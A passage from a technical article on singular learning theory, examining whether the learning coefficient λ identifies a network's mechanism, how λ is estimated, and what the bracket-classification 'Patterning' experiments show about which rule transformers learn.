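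When t = 2, small changes to a and t have no effect, so the excess loss depends only on w, and λ = 1/2. When t = 1/2, a small change to a alters the output, and changing w can't cancel this for every x. The excess loss then behaves like (w − 2)² + a², up to constant factors, and λ = 1. At a million samples, the gap of 1/2 in λ contributes a factor of 1,000 to the odds, even though the direct link computes the answer in both networks. With ten such hidden units at different thresholds, the gap could be 5.

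The networks keep the unit quiet in different ways, which could count as a difference in mechanism if the term is defined broadly. The no-input and no-output networks in Watanabe's example differed in this way, where the whole task was to output zero. But under this definition, a large gap in λ may reflect only the state of unused units, not how the network produces its answers.

In the regression with slope g(w) = (w + 1)(w − 1)², the solutions w = −1 and w = 1 don't differ even in this way. The model multiplies x by zero at both, yet λ is 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1.

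### Two mechanisms with one learning coefficient

Learning coefficients add when the parts of a model are independent. Suppose the parameters form two groups, u and v, the excess loss is K₁(u) + K₂(v), and the prior is flat. The posterior weight near the solution is then proportional to a product of two integrals:

∫ exp(−nK₁(u)) du · ∫ exp(−nK₂(v)) dv

When a model's excess loss K is the sum of two terms with separate parameters and independent priors, the integral of e^(−nK) over the prior is the product of one integral for each term. These integrals shrink as n^(−λ₁) (log n)^(m₁−1) and n^(−λ₂) (log n)^(m₂−1), where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Multiplying them gives λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. A total learning coefficient of 1/2 can therefore come from one term with λ = 1/2 or from two terms with λ = 1/4 each.

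Two noisy programs show how this can hide a difference in mechanism. Their code has two entries, which store the bits 1 and 0. The universal machine misreads the first with probability u and the second with probability v, and we assume that no other errors occur. The copying program reads the first entry once and outputs it. The parity program reads each entry three times, takes the majority reading of each, and outputs 1 if the two majorities differ. Both programs output 1 when every reading is correct.

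H is the average squared probability of a wrong answer. The copying program is wrong with probability u, so H = u². The parity program is wrong with probability about 3u² + 3v², so H ≈ 9(u² + v²)². H is below ε on a strip of area √ε for the copying program and on a quarter-disc of area about 0.26√ε for the parity program, so both have λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With a flat prior, the odds for the copying program settle at about 3.8 to 1. The posterior still favours the copying program, but this preference comes entirely from the constant factors in the two areas and doesn't grow with the data.

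Kurumadani gives a formula that allows many more coincidences. Suppose r of a model's d parameters have independent first-order effects on the log-likelihood ratio, while the other d − r have no effect below order k. If the order-k effects are also independent of the first-order ones, then

λ = ½(r + (d − r)/k)

Each of the r parameters counts as one ordinary parameter, and each of the others counts as 1/k of one. In Kurumadani's example, someone chooses one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. The coins land heads with probabilities 1/2 + θ₁ − θ₂ and 1/2 + θ₂, and the true probability of heads is 1/2. Changing θ₂ alone biases the coins equally in opposite directions, so the first-order effects cancel. The second-order effect is that the two tosses match more often. The excess loss is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ plus smaller terms, which gives λ = ½(1 + 1/2) = 3/4.

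By this formula, a solution with eight parameters has λ = 3 if four have first-order effects and four have second-order effects, or if five have first-order effects and three have third-order effects. Solutions with the same λ therefore don't necessarily have the same local geometry, let alone the same mechanism.

### Coordinates, encoding and data

The invariance of λ is useful because many changes to a network's weights don't change the function the network computes. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit, for example, changes the curvature of the loss but not λ.

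The learning coefficient λ can change under a change of coordinates that has no smooth inverse. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight w and the correct weight is zero. The excess loss is proportional to w², so λ = 1/2. If the model stores the weight as a parameter u with w = u³, the excess loss is proportional to u⁶ and λ = 1/6, even though the model still multiplies its input by the same number. If the correct weight were 1, λ would be 1/2 for both encodings, because the cube function has a smooth inverse near 1.

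λ also depends on the data distribution. A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has λ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ vary independently, but λ = 1/2 if x₂ is always zero, because w₂ is then free. How often each input occurs matters much less. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and the solution is exact on all of them. The excess loss is then a weighted sum of non-negative terms, one for each input. Changing the weights without making any of them zero changes this sum by at most a constant factor, which leaves λ and m unchanged. An input that makes up one in a billion examples affects λ just as much as one that makes up half of them, although its effect on the posterior appears only when n is very large.

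Murfet and Troiani don't expect a Turing machine's program to have a single natural geometry, because the geometry depends on how the universal machine executes the code and where errors can enter. As an extreme case, they describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of simulating that part. The structure of the skipped part then doesn't appear in the geometry, although the program's code is the same. They think this happens because internal structure belongs to the execution of a program and not to its code alone.

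They also consider whether some features of the geometry might be largely independent of the choice of universal machine, as Kolmogorov complexity is. They know of no theory that shows this, and say it is unclear what such a theory could claim. Allowing more steps can also change the geometry, because even if two programs always halt quickly when they run correctly, an error can send either of them into a run that never halts.

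Comparing λ values requires a fixed architecture, encoding and data distribution. The posterior odds between two regions of one model meet this condition automatically, but a general claim that one algorithm has a lower λ than another does not.

### Richer descriptions of the geometry

λ is a single number, and mechanisms that share it may still differ in other features of the loss. Someone could therefore accept that λ doesn't identify mechanisms and still expect the full geometry of the loss to identify them.

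Murfet and Troiani treat the geometry as the complete Taylor expansion of the loss around a solution, where each order adds information. The expansion easily separates the copying program from the parity program, because H starts at second order for copying and at fourth order for parity.

The terms that occur in the expansion give an upper bound on λ but don't determine it. The bound comes from plotting each term as a point whose coordinates are its exponents, then taking the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (s, s, ..., s), then λ ≤ 1/s. For (u² + v²)², the points are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), so s = 2 and the bound is 1/2, which is the true value of λ. The expressions a² + ab + b² and a² − 2ab + b² differ only in the coefficient of ab, so the bound is 1 for both. If a and b can be positive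 or negative, λ is 1 for the first expression but only 1/2 for the second, because the second equals (a − b)² and is zero along the line a = b.

Solutions with the same mechanism can also have different expansions. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes the expansion's coefficients, so they are useful only if the coordinates have a fixed meaning, as error probabilities do in a noisy code. Even in that case, H matches the excess loss only up to constant factors, so their curvatures can differ in size.

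Murfet and Troiani conclude that everything in the geometry is computationally meaningful in a formal sense, because every coefficient of H comes from counts of errors that spoil the output. They restrict this conclusion to features that H shares with the loss. They also say that it seems too strong, and that nobody can settle the question without a clear definition of a program's computational structure.

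The expansion can also fail to distinguish two mechanisms. Suppose a third program reads the first entry once, flips the bit twice and outputs the result. The flips involve no parameters and never go wrong, so the program's answer is wrong with probability u, as for the copying program. The loss is the same function of u and v for both programs, so no measurement of the loss can distinguish them.

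**Restricted learning coefficients.** Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced versions of λ that apply to part of a network or to part of the data. To restrict λ to a component, we hold all other parameters fixed and apply the volume law to the component's own parameters. This shows where the loss is degenerate, which the total doesn't:

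| Learning coefficient | Copying program | Parity program |
|---|---|---|
| Both entries | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First entry only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second entry only | 0 | 1/4 |

The restricted values add up to the total here, but they may not when the parts interact. For the loss a²b² at the origin, changing either parameter alone leaves the loss at zero, so both restricted values are zero, but λ for the two together is 1/2.

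Computing the learning coefficient λ on a subset of the data can show which inputs rely on the same parts of a mechanism. Suppose half the inputs belong to group 1 and half to group 2, and a code has four entries with misreading probabilities w₁ to w₄. A branching program reads the first two entries for group 1 and the last two for group 2. A shared program reads all four for every input. In either program, misreading any one of the entries used for an input makes the answer wrong. Each entry used for at least some of the inputs contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = 2 for both programs on the full data. On group 1 alone, λ falls to 1 for the branching program, because it reads only two entries, and stays at 2 for the shared program.

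A susceptibility measures how the average of a quantity φ(w) over the local posterior (the posterior near the solution) responds to a small shift in the data. Baker and colleagues developed the idea in 2025. The quantity could be, for example, the excess loss when only one component's weights vary. The shift replaces a small share h of the data distribution with a different distribution, such as one consisting only of computer code. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average changes with h at h = 0.

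If L' is the loss on the new distribution, the shift adds h(L' − L) to the loss. Differentiating the average gives

χ = −nβ Cov(φ, L' − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the local posterior and β is a factor that multiplies nL in its exponent (β = 1 for the ordinary posterior). The susceptibility is therefore large when the parameter changes that affect φ also affect the two losses differently.

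If φ is w₁ in the branching program and the data shifts slightly towards group 1, errors in the first two entries increase the loss more, and the average of w₁ falls by half a percent for each percentage point of h. The average of w₃ rises by the same proportion. In the shared program, every input has the same probability of a wrong answer, so the shift changes neither average. λ stays at 2 for both programs because both groups still occur. Susceptibilities can thus detect a dependence on the mix of data that λ can't, and they can link it to particular components. *Patterning* uses them to decide how to change a network's training data.

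These measures distinguish more mechanisms than λ does, but they all use the loss near a solution, so none of them can distinguish the copying program from the one that flips its bit twice.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact values of λ are known for few kinds of network, so researchers usually estimate it. In principle, one could subtract nL_n(w*) from the free energy around a solution w* and divide by log n, but the free energy itself is hard to compute. Lau and colleagues instead use

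λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

E is an average over parameters drawn near w*, with density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). The constant γ controls how strongly the second term keeps the samples close to w*.

The volume law explains why this works. If t stands for nβ and we ignore sampling noise and the γ term, the integral of exp(−tK) near the solution is approximately proportional to t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1), where K is the excess loss. The average of K is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to t, which is about λ/t − (m − 1)/(t log t). Multiplying by t gives λ − (m − 1)/log t. With a million samples and β = 1/log n, t is about 72,000, and for the loss a²b² the estimate, including the constant terms, would be about 0.42 instead of the true λ of 0.5.

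Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe. With β below 1, the sampled parameters spread further from w*, where the excess loss is larger relative to the sampling noise. The noise changes the exponent by an amount of order √β, which is still about 0.27 with a million data points. With that much data, in a regular model with 1,000 parameters that can represent the true distribution, the estimate at the true parameter would average about 464 instead of 500. This bias disappears when the estimate is made at the parameter that best fits the data.

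Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters down the loss gradient on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. Using a batch takes much less computation than using the full dataset at every step, but it removes the guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution.

#### Tests against known values

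The best test of learning coefficient estimates uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These networks compute only linear functions, but many settings of their weights give the same function. Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of this kind with up to 100 million parameters and found that their estimates closely followed the exact values. This was true both at a known minimum and at one that SGD had found.

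Furman and Lau point out that Aoyagi's values are for the global coefficient, which is the smallest λ among all the best solutions, whereas the estimate is for one randomly chosen solution. They expect the two to be close but don't know that they are. Agreement across networks of very different sizes is also weak evidence that the absolute error is small, because an error of 0.1% is 10 if the true value is 10,000.

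For a nonlinear test, Furman and Lau used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The batch-based method gave nearly the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses the full dataset. This is evidence that using batches adds little error, but we can't tell whether either method's estimates are correct, because the true λ is unknown. Lau and colleagues face the same problem with image classifiers and compare only the relative estimates for models trained in similar ways.

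The term with γ can introduce a larger error. Suppose the loss rises as hw²/2 in some direction, where h is now the curvature. That direction should contribute 1/2 to the estimate, but with exact sampling it contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

The contribution is close to 1/2 only if nβh is much larger than γ. If nβh is much smaller, the contribution is proportional to the curvature, so the estimate is not invariant as λ is. However, Furman and Lau found that estimates stayed the same when they rescaled the weights of ReLU networks, provided the sampler adjusted its steps to suit different parameters.

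#### Patterns the estimate can miss

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) study which patterns in text can affect the estimated learning coefficient. They start from a table of how likely each continuation is to follow each context. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, splits the table into patterns called modes and gives each a strength. In a large collection of text, for example, one mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next word "to". In the simplest kind of mode, a context always has the same continuation, which never follows any other context. Its strength is the square root of the context's probability, so rare contexts give weak modes.

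Removing the weak modes gives an approximate data distribution. Chen and Murfet prove that if the model's average loss and gradient hardly change when this distribution replaces the true one, the two distributions give nearly the same λ̂. Let A be an upper bound on the change in the gradient and B an upper bound on the change in the loss. With the settings they take from estimates on the language model Pythia-6.9B (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), and if the gradient is never longer than 10 and the curvature never exceeds 20, the two estimates differ by at most about 10A + 20B, with high probability when there is enough data.

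Two networks could therefore use quite different mechanisms for rare contexts and still have nearly the same λ̂. Increasing β makes weaker modes contribute to the estimate, so Chen and Murfet compare β to a resolution setting. For the same reason, an estimate at nβ = 10 may differ from the λ that determines the posterior odds at a million samples. For example, the excess loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2, but the estimate at nβ = 10 would be about 1/4, even without the γ term.

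The theorem applies only when nβ times the maximum curvature is less than γ, which at these settings means a curvature below 30. But Chen and Murfet cite a maximum of about 150 for a small image network, and they found no measurements for large transformers. The condition also implies that γ outweighs the loss in every direction. By the formula for a quadratic direction, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, so at a regular minimum the estimate would be less than half the true λ. The theorem therefore shows that the estimate can miss weak modes at settings where it is already far from λ.

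λ is defined at a minimum of the population loss, but a trained language model is unlikely to be at one. Chen and Murfet suggest that the model may instead be near a minimum of the loss on an approximate distribution that contains only the patterns it has learned. This could explain why estimates of λ seem stable in practice, though they don't claim to have settled the matter.

#### From estimates to odds

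Errors in λ̂ have a large effect on the implied posterior odds because λ appears in the exponent of n. If one of the two estimates is off by 1, the odds are off by a factor of n, which is a million for a million samples. To get the odds right to within a factor of ten at that sample size, we need to estimate the difference in λ to within 1/6, even if we know the constants exactly.

Using the same settings for both solutions can cancel some of the error. But the bias from γ depends on the curvature around each solution, so it may not cancel when their curvatures differ. For example, suppose one solution has ten quadratic directions with h = 10 and another has eight with h = 100, and the loss is flat in all other directions. Their true learning coefficients are 5 and 4. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the estimates would be about 1.25 and 3.1, which reverses their order.

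## An experiment with two algorithms for classifying brackets

The most direct test of whether λ influences which mechanism a network learns uses networks that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. George Wang and Daniel Murfet changed the data in ways meant to raise λ at the solution for one rule but not the other, then trained new networks to see which rule they learned.

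### Two rules for one training set

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed the task. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false.

Reading a string from left to right, we start at height zero and go up one for each opening bracket and down one for each closing bracket. The Equal-Count rule accepts the string if it ends at height zero, which means it has as many opening as closing brackets. The Nested rule also requires that the height never go below zero, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket.

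| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | accepts | accepts | training |
| `()))()` | rejects | rejects | training |
| `())(()` | accepts | rejects | withheld |

The training set has 200,000 distinct strings. Both rules accept the same half of them and reject the rest. Li and colleagues withheld from training every string on which the rules disagree, and tested the trained networks on 1,000 of these. They counted a rejection as correct, so a network's accuracy on the withheld strings is 0 if it follows Equal-Count exactly and 1 if it follows Nested exactly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training.

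### Which rule the networks learned

When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by how they classified the withheld strings, they found one cluster for each rule and a small third cluster. The 18 networks in the third cluster accept a withheld string if it starts with an opening bracket and reject it otherwise, which gives an accuracy of about 0.55. They can't use this shortcut on the training data, because it would mislabel about half of the false strings.

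The number of layers had a large effect. Of the 90 networks with one layer, 61 followed Equal-Count exactly on the withheld strings, and none learned Nested. Networks with two layers tended towards Nested, and only 2% had an accuracy below 0.2. Networks with three layers varied most. Of these 90, 20 had an accuracy below 0.1 and 13 had an accuracy of 0.9 or above.

Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards Equal-Count and those with two layers towards Nested. The first-bracket shortcut appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Attention heads control which earlier positions the network reads from, and the number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

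Chance also mattered. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, often changed accuracy by 0.1 or more, and in the most extreme case by over 0.9. The type of network can matter even more. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* examines the same kind of ambiguous task and reports that LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, consistently learn the nested rule.

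The clusters match the rules only approximately. Only 53% of the transformers reached an accuracy below 0.2 or above 0.8 and stayed there for the rest of training, and only three rejected every withheld string. A "Nested network" therefore usually follows the rule on most strings, but not all.

### Finding examples that affect one solution more

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet started from 30 of these networks, with two or three layers, four heads per layer and a weight decay of 0.001. For each network and each of 1,024 random training strings, they measured a susceptibility, here the rate at which the estimated λ at the network's solution rises as the string becomes more common in the data.

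They averaged the results over the three networks with the highest accuracy on withheld strings (all about 0.91) and over the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0). They used these averages as the susceptibilities at the Nested and Equal-Count solutions, χ_N and χ_EQ respectively.

These numbers can be used to choose a change in the training data. For example, suppose that adding one unit of one training string raises λ by 3 at Nested and 1 at Equal-Count, and adding one unit of a second string raises λ by 1 at Nested and 3 at Equal-Count. Removing two units of the first and adding two of the second then changes λ by −6 + 2 = −4 at Nested and −2 + 6 = +4 at Equal-Count. If the free energy formula determines which rule networks learn, this change should favour Nested.

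With many strings, the smallest reweighting that lowers λ at Nested and raises it equally at Equal-Count changes the weight of each string in proportion to

(a + b)χ_EQ − (b + c)χ_N

Here a and c are the sums of the squares of χ_N and χ_EQ over all strings, and b is the sum of their products. If a = c, the change is proportional to the gap χ_EQ − χ_N. Wang and Murfet also assume b = 0, but a = c is enough. They use the gap as a guide and look for strings where it is large, whether positive or negative.

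The false strings with the largest excess of χ_N over χ_EQ are valid strings with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(()(()))))`. Wang and Murfet call them "almost nested". The strings at the other extreme were true and had no obvious pattern, so the researchers chose false strings that were nearly as extreme. These "almost equal" strings, such as `)())(())`, have two more brackets of one kind than of the other and spend more steps below height zero than above it.

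They then generated many strings of each type and put them in place of randomly chosen false strings from the original training set:

| | Almost nested | Almost equal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strings generated | 18,300 | 19,000 |
| Copies of each added | 2 | 4 |
| Original false strings removed | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| Share of false strings of this type, before | about 0.5% | about 3.7% |
| Share of false strings of this type, after | about 37% | about 71% |

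By these figures, the almost-equal dataset ends up with slightly more false strings than true ones. Both rules reject every added string, so the additions give no direct information about which rule is right.

### What happened to λ and to the networks

Before training new networks, Wang and Murfet estimated λ again on each dataset for 15 of the original networks, all with three layers. Five of the 15 were among the six they had used to choose the strings, so this check isn't fully independent of the selection. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, one for each combination of 10 random seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

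| Training data | Estimated λ at Equal-Count | Estimated λ at Nested | Mean accuracy of new networks on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost nested added | hardly changed | rose substantially | 0.004 |
| Almost equal added | fell | fell much more | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings raised λ at the Nested solutions and left it nearly unchanged at the Equal-Count ones, as the susceptibilities predicted. All 100 new networks learned Equal-Count.

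The almost-equal strings should have raised λ at the Equal-Count solutions, but λ fell for all the networks, and it fell most at the Nested solutions. The difference in λ between the two therefore still moved in favour of Nested, and the retrained networks also shifted towards Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a prediction based on small changes. This is plausible because this type of string rose from about 4% to about 71% of the false examples. If so, the retraining result supports an explanation based on the λ values measured afterwards, not the prediction that led them to choose these strings.

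They say the almost-equal strings had a weaker effect because these strings were more common in the original data, so adding more made less difference. The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is at least 2.7 standard errors if we treat the networks as independent. Networks that share a seed or a data order may behave alike, which would somewhat weaken the evidence for the rise, but the fall to 0.004 is too large for this to matter.

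#### The missing comparison on the original data

If the posterior's preference for low λ explains what networks learn, it should also explain why most of them learn Equal-Count on the original data. That suggests Equal-Count has the lower λ on that data. *Patterning* plots the λ estimates for all 15 networks, but its text discusses only how they change between datasets and doesn't say which rule has the lower λ on the original data.

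If Nested had the lower λ on the original data, something other than λ would have to explain why most networks learn Equal-Count, and it might also explain why the proportions changed. If Equal-Count had the lower λ, the same account would more easily fit the results from all three datasets, although the constants in the free energy could still matter.

The size of the changes can also test the formula. If every network followed one of the rules exactly, the mean accuracy would be the share of Nested networks, and a rise from 31% to 50% would multiply the odds for Nested by about 2.2. With 200,000 training strings, the λ log n term produces that factor when the gap in λ changes by only 0.065. A change of 1 would multiply the odds by 200,000, and nearly every network would learn Nested. The direction of the result agrees with the formula, but the formula predicts a shift this small only if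 the gap hardly changed or other terms offset most of the change.

### Did λ itself change?

Both types of added string can already occur in the original data. If a solution is exact on every possible input, its λ doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so in that idealised case neither intervention could have changed the true λ. The estimated λ can still change, because it depends on how steeply the loss rises at the scale the sampler explores.

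For the bracket networks, Wang and Murfet set nβ to 100 and γ, which keeps the samples near the trained weights, to 500. Suppose that some direction around a Nested solution affects only the answers on almost-nested strings, and that the loss on each of these strings has a curvature of 1,000 in that direction. These strings make up about 0.25% of the original data, so the average loss has a curvature of 2.5. After the intervention they make up about 18%, and the curvature is about 184. The direction's contribution to the estimate of λ rises from 0.17 to 0.49, although its contribution to the true λ is 1/2 on both datasets.

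The Nested solution would still lose posterior weight in this example. The curvature rises by a factor of 74, which makes the region of good parameters about 8.6 times narrower in that direction. Ten such directions would reduce the weight by a factor of about two billion. This reduction comes from the constant in the volume law and doesn't grow with the number of samples. The experiment could therefore succeed for Bayesian reasons without testing the λ log n term.

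The estimates also assume that each network is at a minimum of the loss. The 15 networks were trained on the original data, so their weights may not minimise the loss on the new datasets. If the sampler can move to parameters with lower loss, the estimate falls. With nβ = 100, each decrease of 0.01 in the average loss of the sampled parameters lowers the estimate by 1.

Moving to a lower loss could explain why the almost-equal strings lowered the estimate for all the networks. The drop would be largest for Nested networks if they had the most room to improve, which is possible because so few of them follow their rule exactly. But moving to a lower loss would not explain why the almost-nested strings raised the estimate, since it would have reduced that estimate too. The result with the almost-nested strings is therefore stronger evidence that the geometry around one solution changed selectively.

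### Explanations that don't need λ

Both rules reject the added strings, but networks that approximate the rules may still have unequal loss, because a network gives probabilities and may be less certain about some strings than others. An almost-nested string goes below zero only at its last two brackets, so a network that detects places where the string goes below zero has little evidence for rejecting it.

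Even very slight uncertainty would matter. At 200,000 samples, a gap of 1 in λ contributes 12.2 nats to the log odds, which is 0.00033 nats for each of the roughly 37,000 almost-nested strings in the new dataset. A Nested solution would lose as much from its higher loss as from a λ higher by 1 if it gave these strings a 99.97% chance of being false while an Equal-Count solution was practically certain. *Patterning* treats both solutions as having zero training loss and doesn't report their losses on the modified datasets.

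Wang and Murfet require that, at every position in an almost-equal string, the string has so far spent at least as many steps below zero as above. Its first bracket must therefore be a closing one. A valid string always starts with an opening bracket, so adding almost-equal strings makes the first bracket much more informative. A classifier that used only the first bracket would correctly label about 75% of the original training data, about 92% of the almost-equal dataset and only 66% of the almost-nested one.

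A network that used this shortcut on the withheld strings would have an accuracy of about 0.55, which is close to the mean of 0.497 for the almost-equal dataset. Wang and Murfet interpret the higher mean as more networks implementing Nested, but the mean can't distinguish between the two explanations. A hundred networks split evenly between the two rules, each following its rule exactly, would give a mean of 0.5, and so would a hundred networks that partly rely on the first bracket. Li and colleagues checked their deeper networks for the shortcut and found none that used it, even among those that passed through similar accuracies in training, but the shortcut helped less on their training data. Sorting each new network's answers by the first bracket of the withheld string would show which explanation is right.

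Li and colleagues found that networks could settle on Equal-Count about as soon as they fitted the training data, while those that learned Nested often settled on it much later. The rule a network ends up with may therefore depend on the signals it gets early in training and on how long training lasts.

The modified datasets change those signals. A random false string often spends many steps below zero, so even a rough check for this helps a network reject it. Almost-nested strings make that check much less useful, because they look valid until the last two brackets. Almost-equal strings make it more useful, because they all go below zero immediately, while their bracket counts differ by only two. Gradient descent could therefore learn Equal-Count more often on the first dataset and Nested more often on the second, even if λ had no influence.

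This explanation overlaps with the one based on λ, because strings that are hard for a Nested network to classify could both make the rule slower to learn and make the network's loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Susceptibilities would then be useful for choosing training data, whether or not λ causes the change in what networks learn.

### What a decisive control would have to separate

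The almost-equal dataset removes two-thirds of the original false strings and repeats each new one four times, so it has far less variety than the original. *Patterning* compares the modified datasets only with the original, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from this loss of variety. A good first control would be a dataset that replaces the same number of false strings with repeated copies of randomly chosen ones.

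To deal with unequal loss, researchers could continue training existing Nested and Equal-Count networks on each modified dataset until the loss stops falling. If the networks keep their rules, researchers could then compare the loss and λ of two solutions that are at least close to minima of the loss on that dataset. This matters most for the almost-nested dataset, because none of the 100 networks trained on it from scratch learned Nested.

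The decisive control would separate the learning coefficient λ from ease of learning. Researchers could measure how easily a network learns a rule by adding some of the withheld strings to the training data, labelled according to that rule. Only that rule then fits all the data, and the number of examples the network needs to reach a given accuracy measures how quickly it learns the rule. They could do this for both rules and with many types of added string.

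They would then look for a type of string that raises λ at Nested solutions without changing the loss there or making Nested harder to learn. If networks trained on the original task with these strings added learn Nested less often, λ or something closely tied to it is the better explanation. If they learn Nested at least as often as before, ease of learning is the better explanation. Adding different amounts of the same strings would also show whether the odds of learning Nested change by the amount predicted from the measured free energies.

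### Different functions and different mechanisms

Nested and Equal-Count give different answers on the withheld strings, so the experiment tests which function a network learns. It doesn't test whether the posterior distinguishes between mechanisms that compute the same function.

The result is a problem for the simplest functional view, on which adding strings that both functions treat alike can't change the odds between them. If training sampled networks according to such a posterior, the almost-nested strings should have had no effect, yet they removed Nested networks almost completely. Something other than the two exact rules must have mattered. It could be the nearby parameters that follow a rule imperfectly, as the argument from λ implies, or the path that gradient descent takes.

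Networks that follow the same rule would test mechanisms more closely. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads whose attention on training strings separated positions below height zero from the other positions. Some of these heads always attended more to positions below zero. Others attended to those positions only if the string also ended below zero, and otherwise attended to the rest. Among the networks with such heads, 9% had only the first type, 81% only the second, and 8% both.

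The two types of head also had different effects. Li and colleagues removed these patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads had attended to positions below zero on withheld strings then followed Nested less closely. Networks with the second type of head on those strings followed it more closely, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted it. Networks that follow roughly the same rule can therefore work differently inside.

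Comparing λ between these groups, with the same architecture and data, would come closer to testing whether the geometry distinguishes mechanisms as well as functions. Nested networks are poor candidates for a strict comparison because only three of the 270 networks reject every withheld string. The 66 networks that accept every withheld string would be better candidates if researchers could show that they count brackets in different ways.

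## Whether gradient descent shares the posterior's preference

Wang and Murfet chose their bracket strings with a formula about the posterior, then trained the networks with SGD. In a footnote, *Patterning* says that the link between the posterior and SGD "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry of the loss predicts what gradient descent selects. It does in the long run for one idealised kind of gradient descent.

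### Gradient descent with added noise

Suppose we add Gaussian noise to each step of gradient descent, with the same strength in every direction and at every point. For small steps, the weights follow

dw = −∇L_n(w) dt + √(2T) dB

where dB is the noise and T, the temperature, sets its strength. One unit of time is 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. If the weights stay in a bounded region, the share of time they spend near each w eventually becomes proportional to exp(−L_n(w)/T). This is the posterior for a flat prior, with 1/T in place of n. The sampler that researchers use to estimate λ relies on the same fact.

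When T is small, we can therefore get the ratio of the times spent near two solutions with the same training loss by replacing n with 1/T in the earlier odds formula. In the regression with slope g(w) = (w + 1)(w − 1)², the long-run odds for w = 1 are about 2.4 T^(−1/4), if we ignore sampling noise.

Unlike with the posterior, more data doesn't by itself strengthen the preference, because T depends on the noise we add and not on the number of samples. The relevant λ is also that of the training loss, which can have a different shape from the population loss. If the regression sample slopes slightly upwards by chance, the single quartic minimum at w = 1 splits into two quadratic ones. λ = 1/4 then describes the process only while T is large enough to blur them together.

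### Drifting along a connected set of solutions

Solutions of equal loss often form a connected set, so the weights can move between them without increasing the loss. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies this movement when the noise is small.

On the loss a²b², for example, plain gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so its starting point determines where on the axes it stops. If the weights have settled on the a-axis, adding noise keeps b slightly away from zero, with an average b² of T/(2a²). The loss then also slopes in the a direction. This slope, 2ab², averages T/a, so a drifts towards zero, and the drift gets stronger as a shrinks. The weights therefore move towards the point where the axes cross, which has a higher multiplicity.

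Larsson sorts the minima of a general analytic loss into layers by λ and m. Deeper layers have smaller λ or, if λ is the same, larger m. In the limit of small noise, the weights should move within a layer until they reach a deeper one. They should end in the deepest layer they can reach without leaving the set of minima.

Watanabe's three-parameter network has such a path between two mechanisms, running from the no-output line, where λ = 1, to the no-input line, where λ = 3/4. Around the no-output line, the cross-section of the low-loss region is proportional to 1/b², where b is the weight into the hidden unit. This causes a drift of 2T/b towards the point where the two lines cross, so b² falls at an average rate of 2T. A no-output network with b = 1 would reach the crossing after an average time of 1/(2T), which is 50,000 steps with T = 0.001 and η = 0.01. It would then wander along the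 no-input line, so the noise would have replaced its mechanism with one that gives the same outputs and has a smaller λ.

Larsson doesn't prove that the weights follow this limiting process. The theorem shows that certain integrals, which determine the noisy process at each noise level, converge to integrals that determine a process on each layer. How to join the layers into one process is still open. The theorem also requires that the loss is analytic and that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Larsson says that weight decay fits into the theory and produces an extra drift towards smaller weights.

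### Solutions separated by higher loss

No path of equal loss joins w = −1 and w = 1 in the regression example. To cross between them, the noise must carry w over a hill of height 0.70. Kramers' formula, a standard result about such crossings, gives the average waiting time:

| T | Long-run odds for w = 1 | Average time to cross from w = −1 to w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 900,000 |
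| 0.01 | 7.7 | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Lowering T strengthens the preference for w = 1 only as a power of 1/T but increases the crossing time exponentially. The preference is therefore weak at noise levels where crossing takes a practical amount of time.

When crossing takes longer than training, the solution depends on where training starts. In this example, plain gradient descent goes to w = −1 from any point below w = −1/3 and to w = 1 from any point above it. If starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, 58% of runs end at w = 1, so the odds are 1.4 to 1, compared with posterior odds of 77 to 1 at a million samples. Replacing the factor (w − 1)² with (w − 1)⁴ would halve λ at w = 1 but raise the share of runs that end there only to 65%.

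### The noise in SGD

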